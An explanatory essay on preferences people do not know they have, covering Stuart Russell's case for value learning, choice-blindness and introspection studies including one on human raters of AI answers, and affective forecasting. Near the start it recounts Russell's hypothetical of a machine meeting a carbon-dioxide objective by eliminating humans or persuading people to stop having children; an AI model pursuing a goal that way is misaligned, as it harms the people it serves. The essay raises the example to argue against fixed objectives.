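# Preferences people do not know they have, and how far they can be learned from behaviour

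## What does it mean to have a preference without knowing it?

A person prefers one outcome to another if they rank it higher, whether or not they have ever said so. A preference is unknown to its holder if they cannot report it correctly. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all argued over such preferences, and the subject became practical when artificial intelligence researchers began to design machines that infer what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal. It is unclear what such a machine could learn if people do not know what they want.

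On episode 94 of Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the colour of the sky as an example of something people may have preferences about without knowing it. Carroll had asked whether a machine that learns people's wishes would grow more and more certain of them, and Russell thought that in practice it would never learn enough to predict them all. Development economists and moral philosophers have written whole books about human needs, he said, but none mentions what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it to find out how upset they would get. He guessed that people would mostly mind the change itself, but added that they might like the new colour better and that he did not know.

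Russell gave two more examples. The first was the durian, a fruit with a smell so strong that, by his account, passengers on one flight forced the captain to turn back and unload a cargo of it. Other people think it is the best food on earth. Russell had never tasted or smelt one, so he did not know which group he belonged to. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) explains that he put off trying durian until after publication to stay neutral. The second example was a sixteen-year-old school leaver who must choose between coal mining and librarianship with only vague images of either.

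In the book, Russell splits the young person's doubt about careers into three parts: how she would react to coal dust compared with book dust, how she might make the best of each career, and whether the local mine will stay open. Only the first is about her own tastes, so the career example is a less pure case of an unknown preference than the durian.

### Why whole futures, and why no built-in objective

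Russell uses "preference" to cover more than choices between items on a menu. If a person could watch two films, each showing a life they might lead in enough detail to count as a virtual experience of it, they could then say which life they preferred, or that they did not mind. Russell calls that ranking a preference. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives a more technical version, in which preferences are among lotteries (gambles with known odds) over complete futures.

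Stuart Russell defines preferences over complete futures for two reasons. A choice between the bare words "librarian" and "coal miner" reflects both taste and ignorance about the jobs, so he treats it only as indirect evidence of a preference. Small requests also leave most of what matters unsaid. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast interview that shares its title with his book, he gives the example of someone who asks for coffee. They would rather have coffee than not, but they do not want anyone killed or their bank account emptied to get it. A complete future includes the coffee, all the consequences of fetching it, and even the colour of the sky.

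Preferences that people do not know they have are a problem for the usual way of building AI systems, which Russell calls the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine optimises it. To write a correct objective for a powerful machine, they would have to rank every feature of the world that the machine might alter, including those that nobody has had reason to rank. On Mindscape, Russell gives the example of a machine told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest plan is to eliminate humans. If the designers forbid killing, the machine could still achieve its objective through a long campaign to persuade everyone to stop having children. Each amendment covers only the case that its author thought of. If nobody thought to mention the colour of the sky, a plan that repaired the climate but turned the sky orange would still satisfy the objective.

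Russell concludes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what they are, and that it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. He allows an exception where a machine can do so little that people can state the relevant objective completely, as in Go. Outside such cases, the argument against writing the objective down looks strong. It gives less support to the idea that a machine could learn what people were unable to write down, since people who left the sky off their list may, for the same reason, never have shown in their behaviour that they care about it.

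### Four conditions

"People do not know what they want" can describe at least four conditions, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

A person can have a preference that already affects how they react, even though they have never put it into words. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human–robot interaction, says in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance", yet they have many other preferences about the ride. A passenger who has never thought about how slow is too slow will still complain when the car crawls.

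A person may also feel sure of a preference and be wrong. In Russell's *Human Compatible*, a woman named Harriet is sure she would dislike durian and goes out of her way to avoid it, until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. Her choices would have misled an observer as badly as her words, because both came from the same false belief. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites the book for the general possibility that people may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences.

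Russell's own position before his first durian is different again, because he has no answer at all rather than a mistaken one. He calls this epistemic uncertainty, and no amount of thought will remove it. By contrast, a Go player who cannot say which of two board positions she prefers is uncertain because the consequences run too far ahead to calculate, so in principle more thinking would help. On the podcast Russell said that he would have to experience durian to find out whether he liked it. In the book he qualifies this, saying that he could also learn something by comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters. A machine that detected a strong genetic aversion in Harriet could be nearly certain of her reaction while she still did not know it herself. So people with only their own thoughts to go on do need the experience to learn their preference, but an outsider with the right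 data may be able to predict it beforehand.

Finally, there may be no settled preference to find. Suppose someone prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. No ranking fits these preferences, and he would pay a little to swap a plain pizza for sausage, again to swap that for pineapple, and a third time to get back to plain. Russell says that no machine could ever satisfy such a person, though it could at least make sure he got some pizza. In a milder case, a person neither ranks one option above the other nor regards them as equal. Asked to choose, they may still make up an answer on the spot from whatever cues are present, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

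| Example | Condition | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger who asks only for collision avoidance | Held but never formulated | She answers at once when someone asks about speed, repeats the answer weeks later, and her past driving fits it |
| Harriet, sure that she dislikes durian | Misreported | Having tasted it unawares, she goes on choosing it |
| Russell before his first durian | Reaction that he has yet to discover | His guesses beforehand are no better than chance; his reactions afterwards are strong and repeat themselves |
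| School leaver and the two jobs | Mostly a reaction yet to discover | Full facts about pay and prospects leave the doubt in place; some months in each job remove it |
| Eater with circular tastes | No settled preference | His choices keep going round, or flip with the wording, even after he has tried everything |
| Colour of the sky | Could be any of the four | Nobody has yet offered the choice |

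Such evidence is seldom as clear as a table makes it look. We would expect a prompt, confident answer from someone who already had an unspoken preference about the colour of the sky, but people can also be prompt and confident about things they have just made up. The question therefore needs to be asked again later, in different words. A conflict between what someone says and what they do proves that something has gone wrong, but not which of the two to believe. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. An observer who assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. Silence is ambiguous too, so an observer learns very little from the fact that people have never asked for a green sky. Machines will have to guess whether people considered an option and rejected it or never thought of it, according to the notes to a podcast interview with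 Russell by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice.

Russell's book says that if a preference had no effect on any actual or *hypothetical* choice, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists. Including hypothetical choices gives meaning to a preference about the colour of the sky, because nobody has had that choice, but a person may well be disposed to choose blue if they had it. Saying that someone has an unknown preference is therefore a claim about what they would choose in a situation that has never arisen. If their choice would depend on how someone put the question, there is no single answer to what they would choose. Russell mostly assumes that there is an answer, fixed by who the person is now, though he limits this to "many cases" and admits that the whole notion of a preference is an idealisation.

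### Liking and preferring

The durian example concerns liking, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. The way people rank experiences can differ from how those experiences felt. Russell recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus another half-minute of it, yet when asked which they would rather repeat, the great majority chose the longer.

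Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and mostly ignore its duration. He called the choice a mistake. Russell is less sure, because people need not rank experiences by adding up how each moment felt. Suppose one experience has five moments with a pleasure of 10 each, and another has one moment at 40 and four at zero. The first has the larger total, 50 against 40, but Harriet may simply prefer the second. The cold-water subjects may have chosen wrongly, but the experiment alone is not enough to tell. It does show that someone can fully feel both experiences and still rank them in a way that an observer with a perfect record of their feelings would have predicted wrongly.

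Russell could find out whether he likes durian by tasting it. That wouldn't settle whether he prefers a future with a lot of durian in it, which might depend on how his housemates feel about the fruit.

A month under a green sky would teach people how it feels to look at, but someone might still prefer a blue one because they think nobody had the right to change it, or for the sake of people not yet born. A blind person could hold the same view just as firmly. Trying out a green sky would not reveal that preference, but fifteen minutes' thought might. Russell's remarks blend two different responses, minding that the sky has changed and liking the new one better. He says that preferences extend arbitrarily far into the future, but his two films show a life as the person would live it, so the colour of the sky after that person's death has no obvious place in them. The version with lotteries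 over complete futures can include it.

### How an observer might learn a preference

An observer, whether a researcher or a machine, can go by what people say they prefer (stated preferences) or infer their preferences from their choices (revealed preferences). Elicitation is any procedure for drawing preferences out. For instance, a car designer offers test subjects cars with different paint, seating and cup holders, and calculates from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Russell points out that this usually assumes people can see the value of each option straight away, which nobody can do with a career.

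Observers often want to express a person's preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Economists call this a utility function. People need not have these numbers in their heads. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, such as not running in circles, behaves as if maximising the average value of some such function. No reward function exists for the man with the pizzas, because his preferences do run in circles.

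Value learning means having a machine infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. One method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns them. The inverse method infers the rewards from the behaviour. Russell came to it in 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They knew how flies and cockroaches moved but not what the insects were optimising.

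In his example with people, a robot called Robbie has to estimate how much Harriet prefers an aisle seat to a window seat on a plane. Robbie starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before seeing evidence. Harriet then accepts the window seat the airline gave her without looking at the seat map, though she probably noticed which seat it was and was in no hurry. Someone who badly wanted an aisle seat would rarely do that, so Robbie's posterior, the probabilities after the evidence, shifts towards indifference or a preference for windows. The inference depends on Harriet having been able to choose an alternative, which nobody has been able to do with the sky.

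In an assistance game, a machine serves a person whose reward function it does not know, and its only aim is to maximize that function. The person knows that the machine is learning from her, so she may act in order to teach it, and the machine can allow for this when it interprets her actions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the game as an exchange of signals in which the person sends a set of her choices, and the assistant uses them to estimate her utility and recommend acts she could not have identified on her own. In this version, she lacks knowledge about the available acts, but her choices are still a guide to what she values.

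The basic assistance game goes further and assumes that the person knows her own reward function. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions a 2019 variant by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that drops this assumption, but much practical advice still relies on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the reward as a hidden quantity with a probability distribution, and recommends caution or human review when that distribution is wide. Review works well for the passenger in the slow car, who can answer as soon as someone asks her, but it would not have revealed whether Russell likes durian, because he had never tried it.

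## Can people find out what they prefer by looking inward?

A machine could ask people what they want, if they can find out themselves. The obvious way to find out is introspection, which means attending to one's own mind without observing one's own behaviour. This seems to work well enough for the passenger in the slow car. Since the 1970s psychologists have tried to measure how much people can learn this way, usually by setting up a choice about which the experimenter knows something the chooser does not.

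In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little ability to report accurately on the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the interviewers asked about it directly.

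The researchers discovered this effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people through the smell of the clothes. They found the same bias to the right in a study of 378 people and four different nightgowns.

The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen, but they may still have been right about what they preferred. A shopper who says that the last pair looks best to her is reporting her opinion correctly. The pairs were identical, so there was no truer ranking of her own for her to overlook. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stocking case, argues that researchers expected introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision, when its proper target is the decision process itself. It also argues that they failed to distinguish introspection from reasoning and from looking back on the decision.

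The complaint seems fair, but ignorance of one's reasons still matters to an observer. Suppose the shopper says she chose her pair for its sheerness. An observer who believes her will expect her to choose sheer stockings next time and will pay no attention to how the shop lays them out. To predict from one choice how a person will respond to things she has not yet seen, the observer has to know which features counted, and people can be wrong about that even when they are right about what they picked.

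### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly make someone choose as they did, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Knit, weave and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking stockings, unlike their place on a table.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgement.

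For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The women who were only guessing did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, so their reports were no guide to the real effects, and the guessers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

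The same test applies to unknown preferences. If someone says that they would like the sky to stay blue, a stranger could have guessed that answer, so it does not show that the person found the preference by looking inward.

Psychologists have disputed this work almost from the start. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published a reply in 1978, and in 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks published a critical review of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. Some weaknesses are visible in the original article. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They also concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

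A further difficulty comes from the researchers' guess that the position effect arose because shoppers worked from left to right and held off from choosing the early pairs, as people do when they shop around. In that case, a shopper might have compared each pair with the one before and kept the newer one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order of comparison, and "I went by the quality" would be a fairly accurate account of what she did. It is also impossible to tell from the study whether any particular person's denial was false, because about 13 of the 52 would have picked the pair on the right even with no position effect.

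### Choices that the experimenter swapped

The case against introspection would be stronger if people could be wrong about what they had chosen, as well as why. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) said that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme had continued it. They offered to continue it with their own research on choice blindness, their term for people's failure to notice that what they have received is not what they chose.

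*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment. As NEJM Clinician describes the design, 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. On six of the trials, the experimenter immediately showed them what was supposedly the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On three of those six, the experimenter had secretly substituted the face they had rejected.

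*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. These explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for their real choices, *The Psychologist* reported. Johansson told the magazine that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so.

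Taste and smell gave a similar result. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers to try two jams or two teas and say which they preferred. The experimenters then switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. According to MindBlog's *Choice blindness at the marketplace* (2010), they detected no more than half even when the pairs were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas that smelt of mango and of Pernod. The Psychologist reports that giving shoppers more reason to care did not change the detection rate.

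Someone who sincerely explains a choice they did not make cannot be reporting how they actually chose, so these experiments strengthen the case against trusting people's reports of their reasons. It is less clear whether the experiments show that people do not know what they prefer. Someone who slightly prefers one jam, but praises the other when given a spoonful of it, may have forgotten the first taste or may never have cared much. She might still pick the same jam as before if she saw both jars again with their labels showing.

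There is some evidence that people might not be able to find out what they prefer by looking inward. Wu cites later work by Johansson's group in which people were given an option they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and the swap affected their later choices. This suggests that the swap changed their preferences, or that they were constructing their preferences as they chose, in which case there was little to find by looking inward.

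Detection rates also depend on the topic and on what counts as detection. In a survey of moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, more than for faces, though many still defended the opposite of what they had said. A 2025 study that measured people's pupils suggests that some people who report nothing have detected the swap at some level. The published rates count the people who speak up, so they may exaggerate how often people miss the swap.

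### The same test on people who rate AI answers

Developers of language models often train them on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score new answers. The method treats each choice as a sign of something stable in the person who made it.

Wu ran the choice-blindness test on this task with 50 people hired online, who each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that identified it as their choice, and Wu asked them to justify it. They had no label to check and could not see both answers together. People objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

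In one case, a participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star, and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet and outshines everything in the night sky except the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer for giving specific and accurate information.

Some participants wrote justifications that matched the answer they had originally picked, even though the screen showed a different one. Nine people objected to none of the swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. So the 9% is probably an underestimate of how many people sensed that something was wrong.

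Wu takes the result as evidence that the way developers ask for preferences partly constructs the preferences used in training. The 91% miss rate means that people's later explanations are a poor check on their earlier choices, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to clean up the data by asking raters to justify themselves. It does not mean that 91% of the ratings are wrong, because the swap came after the person had chosen, and nobody swaps anything in ordinary rating work.

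Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which is more worrying for the ratings themselves. But this figure compares different people, who may just have different tastes. To find out whether one rater's preference is stable, an experimenter would have to show the same rater the same pair twice.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the human choices deliberately reversed. Reversing the clearest 30% of choices did little harm, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed what the model learned. One would also expect people to have the least to report in close cases. All of this comes from one single-author preprint with a small sample, but the human result is similar to the one for faces.

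### Looking outward, or reading the signs

People may be unable to observe their own mental processes, but they usually know when they want something as ordinary as a cup of tea. Philosophers disagree about how people know this.

Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, argues that people find out what they want by looking at the world. He starts from an example about belief by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which Roche (2023) quotes in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*. Someone who wonders whether they believe there will be a third world war considers whether there will be one, rather than searching their mind for the belief. If they conclude that there will, they can say they believe it, and they can hardly be wrong, because in reaching that conclusion they have come to believe it.

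Byrne extends this to wanting. A companion asks him whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, and hardly at all about his own state of mind. He decides that the Indian restaurant is the best option and replies that he wants to go there.

But the rule "If something is the best option, conclude that you want it" is wrong. Byrne might also want to go to the sushi bar, even though it comes second. Or he might dislike both kinds of food and choose the Indian restaurant only to avoid offending a friend, in which case it is the best option but he does not want it. He therefore changes the rule to "If something is a *desirable* option, conclude that you want it." By "desirable" he means having qualities, such as pleasantness, that cause people to want a thing. The word cannot mean that he already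 wants it, because that would make the rule circular.

This rule can fail too. Byrne imagines lying on a sofa in low spirits, knowing that a bicycle ride by the river would be pleasant and would cheer him up, but not wanting to go. He thinks he would not be fooled, because he could see that he intended to stay on the sofa even though staying had nothing to recommend it. He argues that what people want mostly matches what they judge desirable, and that this is enough for the rule to give them knowledge. Roche notes that some of Byrne's critics find this link much weaker than the one between judging something true and believing it.

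Byrne discusses wanting and leaves out preference for lack of space. To rank two outcomes, a person would have to apply his method to each and then compare the results. His examples are all actions, but a person can also want a state of affairs that is not an action, such as the sky being a particular colour. Roche extends the method to states of affairs in general, and adds that the judgement has to take everything into account. For example, Roche loves music and knows a great teacher, but has no time and a bad back, and so concludes that learning the tuba would be undesirable on the whole and that he does not want to do it.

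Krista Lawlor, another philosopher, holds that people learn what they want by interpreting their own feelings and conduct over time. A woman who is unsure whether she wants to move to the coast might notice that she keeps looking at photographs of harbours and that she felt flat for days when a seaside job went to someone else. She might then conclude that she wants to move, because that best explains both clues. This is only partly introspection, because her feelings are inside her but a friend could also observe her conduct. Some philosophers go further and hold that people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's.

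The stocking shoppers fit Byrne's account rather well. They looked at the stockings and judged the last pair best. On his view, they could know from this that they wanted that pair, even though its position had helped produce the judgement. People can therefore be right about what they want even when the want depends on an accident whose influence they would deny.

### Asking someone about the sky

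Suppose a researcher asks a woman whether she would like a green sky, and she has never thought about it before. By Byrne's method, she would think about green skies, perhaps wondering what sunsets would look like or whether it would feel like living in an aquarium. If she decided that a green sky would be undesirable, she would say that she did not want one. This might take her a few seconds.

Her answer could be sincere and correct without revealing a preference she already had. Byrne says he had no desire to eat at the restaurant until his companion asked, and that he formed the desire by making up his mind. He adds that even when he has wanted to go for some time, the only thing that comes to mind may be that the restaurant is the best option. If so, the woman may be unable to tell an old preference about the sky from one she has just formed. Her answer would also depend on what happened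 to occur to her, so mentioning sunsets in the question might change it.

If she has to interpret her own feelings and conduct, as Lawlor holds, she has very little evidence, because she has never chosen a sky or missed one. She may dislike weeks of grey cloud, or have felt uneasy under the orange smoke of a wildfire, but those reactions could be about light and danger, so she ought to say that she does not know. She could get some evidence by looking at a doctored photograph and noticing whether she recoils, though people often misjudge how they will feel about things they have only imagined.

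On Byrne's account she should usually have an answer, but on Lawlor's she should usually have none. Researchers could test this by asking people about several things that have never varied for them, asking again a month later, and having strangers guess each person's replies. If the strangers' guesses predicted the later answers as well as people's own first answers did, then by Nisbett and Wilson's test nobody would have been introspecting. The studies using stockings, faces and jam cannot settle the question, because people have handled, seen and eaten such things all their lives.

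Confident answers also call for caution. Byrne imagines an office worker, Jim, who says that he wants tea. Other people are right to believe him, because when tea arrives he drinks it and is visibly satisfied. Someone who states a preference about the sky may sound just as authoritative, but no similar behaviour follows to support the answer.

### What people can report

People who distrust introspection usually cite Nisbett and Wilson. But Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what their current sensations are and what they are attending to, and that they know more than any observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. In their view, people lack access to the processes that produce these things, so reports of liking can still be accurate. Byrne gives the example of tasting an Indian spinach dish for the first time. When asked whether he likes it, he can answer by attending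 to the flavour.

People also remember their own past reactions. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a man who knows that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back can explain his irritation better than an onlooker could. People can also report their reasons well when they have learned explicit rules. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers showed at least some insight into how they weighed different factors, though Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were reciting what they had been taught.

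People's reports of what they want are probably most reliable when the option is familiar and close at hand. Byrne thinks that if Jim says he wants tea, his claim is nearly beyond question, but that it would not be unusual to doubt whether he really wants to run the company or stay single forever. Most preferences about whole futures seem open to the same kind of doubt.

People know something about where their attention has been, so they can probably also report fairly accurately that they have never considered a subject. An observer who cannot tell this from their silence could often find out by asking "have you ever thought about this?" before "which would you prefer?"

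## How well can people judge something they have never experienced?

Someone who has never tried a thing can still imagine it and predict how it would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. They test its accuracy by comparing people's predictions with what the same people, or others who went through the event, later say they felt.

In *Affective Forecasting*, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) split a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. They think people usually get the first part right. In one of their experiments, students competed for a hypothetical date, and every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing. The winners were in a better mood on average. The Happier Lives Institute (2025), a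 research organisation, also found no notable errors about whether a feeling will be good or bad to discuss in its report *Affective forecasting*.

That helps less with durian than it seems to, because nearly everyone has won and lost often enough to know they prefer winning. Wilson and Gilbert say that people are most accurate in areas where they have some experience, and that someone who expects a first roller coaster ride to be thrilling may find it horrible.

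People may also expect the wrong emotion in an unfamiliar situation. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance in which women read about a job interview with sexually harassing questions. They predicted that they would mainly feel angry. Women who were asked these questions in an actual interview were mainly afraid, and relatively few reported anger. An observer who relied on the predictions would have expected protests, and might have taken silence to mean that the women did not mind.

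### Tenure and student housing

Most of the research is about how strong feelings are and how long they last. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be in general, from 1 to 7, at various times after getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post). They also asked 47 others who had been given tenure there, and 20 who had been denied it, to rate how happy they actually were.

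For the first five years, the assistant professors expected to average 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it, a gap of about two and a half points. People whose decisions fell within the past five years reported 5.24 and 4.71, a gap of about half a point. For the five years after that, the assistant professors predicted 5.65 and 4.97, close to the reported averages of 5.82 and 5.23. So they knew they would get over a refusal, but expected it to take longer than it seems to have taken other people.

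Only seven of the people who replied had missed tenure in the past five years, which is very few to base an average on. The study also compares different people, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that those who would have been most miserable without tenure may have worked hardest to get it. The people who missed it may therefore have been the ones who cared least.

To get round this, the researchers followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had predicted that their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07, but it was 5.33. They also thought better of George Bush, the winner, than they had expected to, although he had not yet taken office. But the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters by telephone.

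Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) ran a cleaner test using a housing lottery at Harvard. The university assigned students to houses at random, so those in undesirable houses were no different from the others to begin with. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in a short review also called *Affective Forecasting*, report that students predicted their house would make a large difference to their overall happiness a year later, on a seven-point scale. When the year had passed, students in desirable and undesirable houses were almost equally happy.

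These students had also focused on the wrong features. According to The Harvard Crimson (2010), they said that social life, community and relationships with roommates would matter most to their happiness. Just before they learned their assignments, however, they put much more emphasis on the buildings, which differed a lot from house to house and so were easy to compare. This mistake is more serious than exaggeration, because it may lead a student to rank the houses in the wrong order.

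### Why the forecasts overshoot

People who imagine an event tend to think about that event and little else. A football fan who pictures the day after a big win leaves out the car that needs fixing and the deadline at work. Wilson and Gilbert call this focalism, and report that fans made more moderate predictions after thinking carefully about what else they would be doing.

People also underestimate how good they are at explaining bad news away. In one experiment, participants who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had rejected them than if a team had, presumably because one person's judgment is easier to dismiss. People who only predicted their reactions did not foresee this difference. Gilbert and colleagues called this oversight immune neglect, by analogy with the immune system, which fights infection without people noticing.

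People judging something completely new may also imagine the wrong thing. Gilbert and colleagues observe that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly from a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. Someone who predicts how blindness would feel has probably pictured only one version. Russell's school leaver, with her vague images of mining and librarianship, has the same problem.

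It is hard to tell how much inexperience itself contributes to such errors. In another part of the 1998 research, 194 students who had never been through a romantic break-up predicted a happiness of 3.89 two months after one. The 36 students whose break-ups were that recent reported 5.42. But the researchers did not ask students who had already had a break-up to forecast another, so inexperience may not have caused the others' error. Single students predicted quite accurately how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and those who had been through a break-up made almost the same predictions as those who had not.

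### How much of the error comes from the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the way researchers asked their questions had produced part of the error. A forecaster asked how happy she will be in general two months after a break-up may think the question is about her feelings towards the break-up, because it mentions the break-up. Someone who has had one just says how happy she is these days, and may be thinking about something else. If so, the two ratings measure different things, and the gap between them is partly an artefact. Levine and colleagues held that people can accurately predict the intensity of their feelings about the event itself.

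Gilbert and colleagues considered a similar objection in 1998. They answered that forecasters who forget they will have other things on their minds by then are making a real mistake about the future. They also pointed to their laboratory experiments, in which people reported their feelings so soon after the bad news that they could hardly have forgotten it.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the statistical summary of earlier research by Levine's group had left out many contrary studies, miscoded others, used a faulty classification and merged conditions meant to have opposite effects. Levine's group redid the analysis with the exclusions and recodings that Wilson and Gilbert had recommended. Forecasts were still more accurate when people reported their feelings about the event, or reported them immediately, than when they reported their general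 happiness after a delay.

A misread question probably accounts for some of the gap in the tenure study, but it cannot easily explain other evidence of error. In one version of the dating game, Wilson and Gilbert offered students a herbal drug that would supposedly lift their mood. Students who imagined losing chose a significantly larger dose than students who had really lost. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with their actual satisfaction. The buyers were more satisfied after moving in, but they systematically overestimated how much of the gain would last. A question about life satisfaction in five years need not mention a house, so it is less likely to be misunderstood in the way Levine's group described.

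People therefore seem better at predicting how they will feel about something than how much it will change their lives. When they choose an ice cream, how they will feel about it is nearly all that matters, but a choice between whole futures depends much more on how much each would change their lives.

Exaggerating how strongly two outcomes will affect them does no harm if people only have to rank the outcomes. The assistant professors were probably right that they would be happier with tenure than without it, but the size of the difference matters when they decide how many weekends to give up for tenure. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a gamble with equal chances of winning $5 and losing $3. Most people refused it because they predicted that losing would affect them more than winning, but when people played, losing did not affect them more. Someone might still want tenure for the research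 it allows, even after learning that it would not make them much happier.

### Asking someone who has tried it

People who distrust their imagination could ask someone who has had the experience. Gilbert and three co-authors tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In the first experiment, which Time described, undergraduate women each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, some saw his photograph and a short profile with facts such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him.

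The women who had only the number predicted more accurately how much they would enjoy themselves. A second experiment, about reactions to an evaluation by a peer, had the same result. Participants and independent judges both believed that information about the event would be the better guide.

The samples were small, with 25 people in the first experiment and 88 in the second. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the advantage at 30 to 60 per cent, and advised anyone thinking of a cruise to ask a stranger who had just got off the boat. Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself.

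How well another person's rating predicts one's own depends on how much people agree. Another woman's rating of a man is useful if women mostly agree about which men are good company. Durian divides people into lovers and haters, so one stranger's opinion is little help in predicting whether a newcomer will like it. Averaging the ratings of a thousand strangers would be no better, since the result might be a middling rating that hardly anybody would give.

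The cruise passengers are people who thought they would like cruises, and someone who has always avoided cruises may well react differently. The same problem arises when parents are asked about parenthood or divers about diving. The housing lottery avoided it because chance decided who lived where.

The best person to ask about durian would be someone whose reactions to other strong foods have matched one's own. A close relative might also be a good choice, for the same reason that Russell thought comparing DNA could help. One can work out how close the match has to be for such a person's opinion to be useful.

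### The durian ice cream

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a customer choosing between vanilla and durian ice cream. The figures here are illustrative. Each ice cream costs 2. The customer knows that vanilla is worth 3 to her, so buying it leaves her 1 better off. She has never tasted durian, and she thinks she is equally likely to love it, which would be worth 100, or hate it, which would be worth −80 because the taste would linger all afternoon.

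If she has to choose without tasting, the expected gain from durian is:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 − 2 = 8

This is more than 1, so she should buy the durian, although half the time she will regret it.

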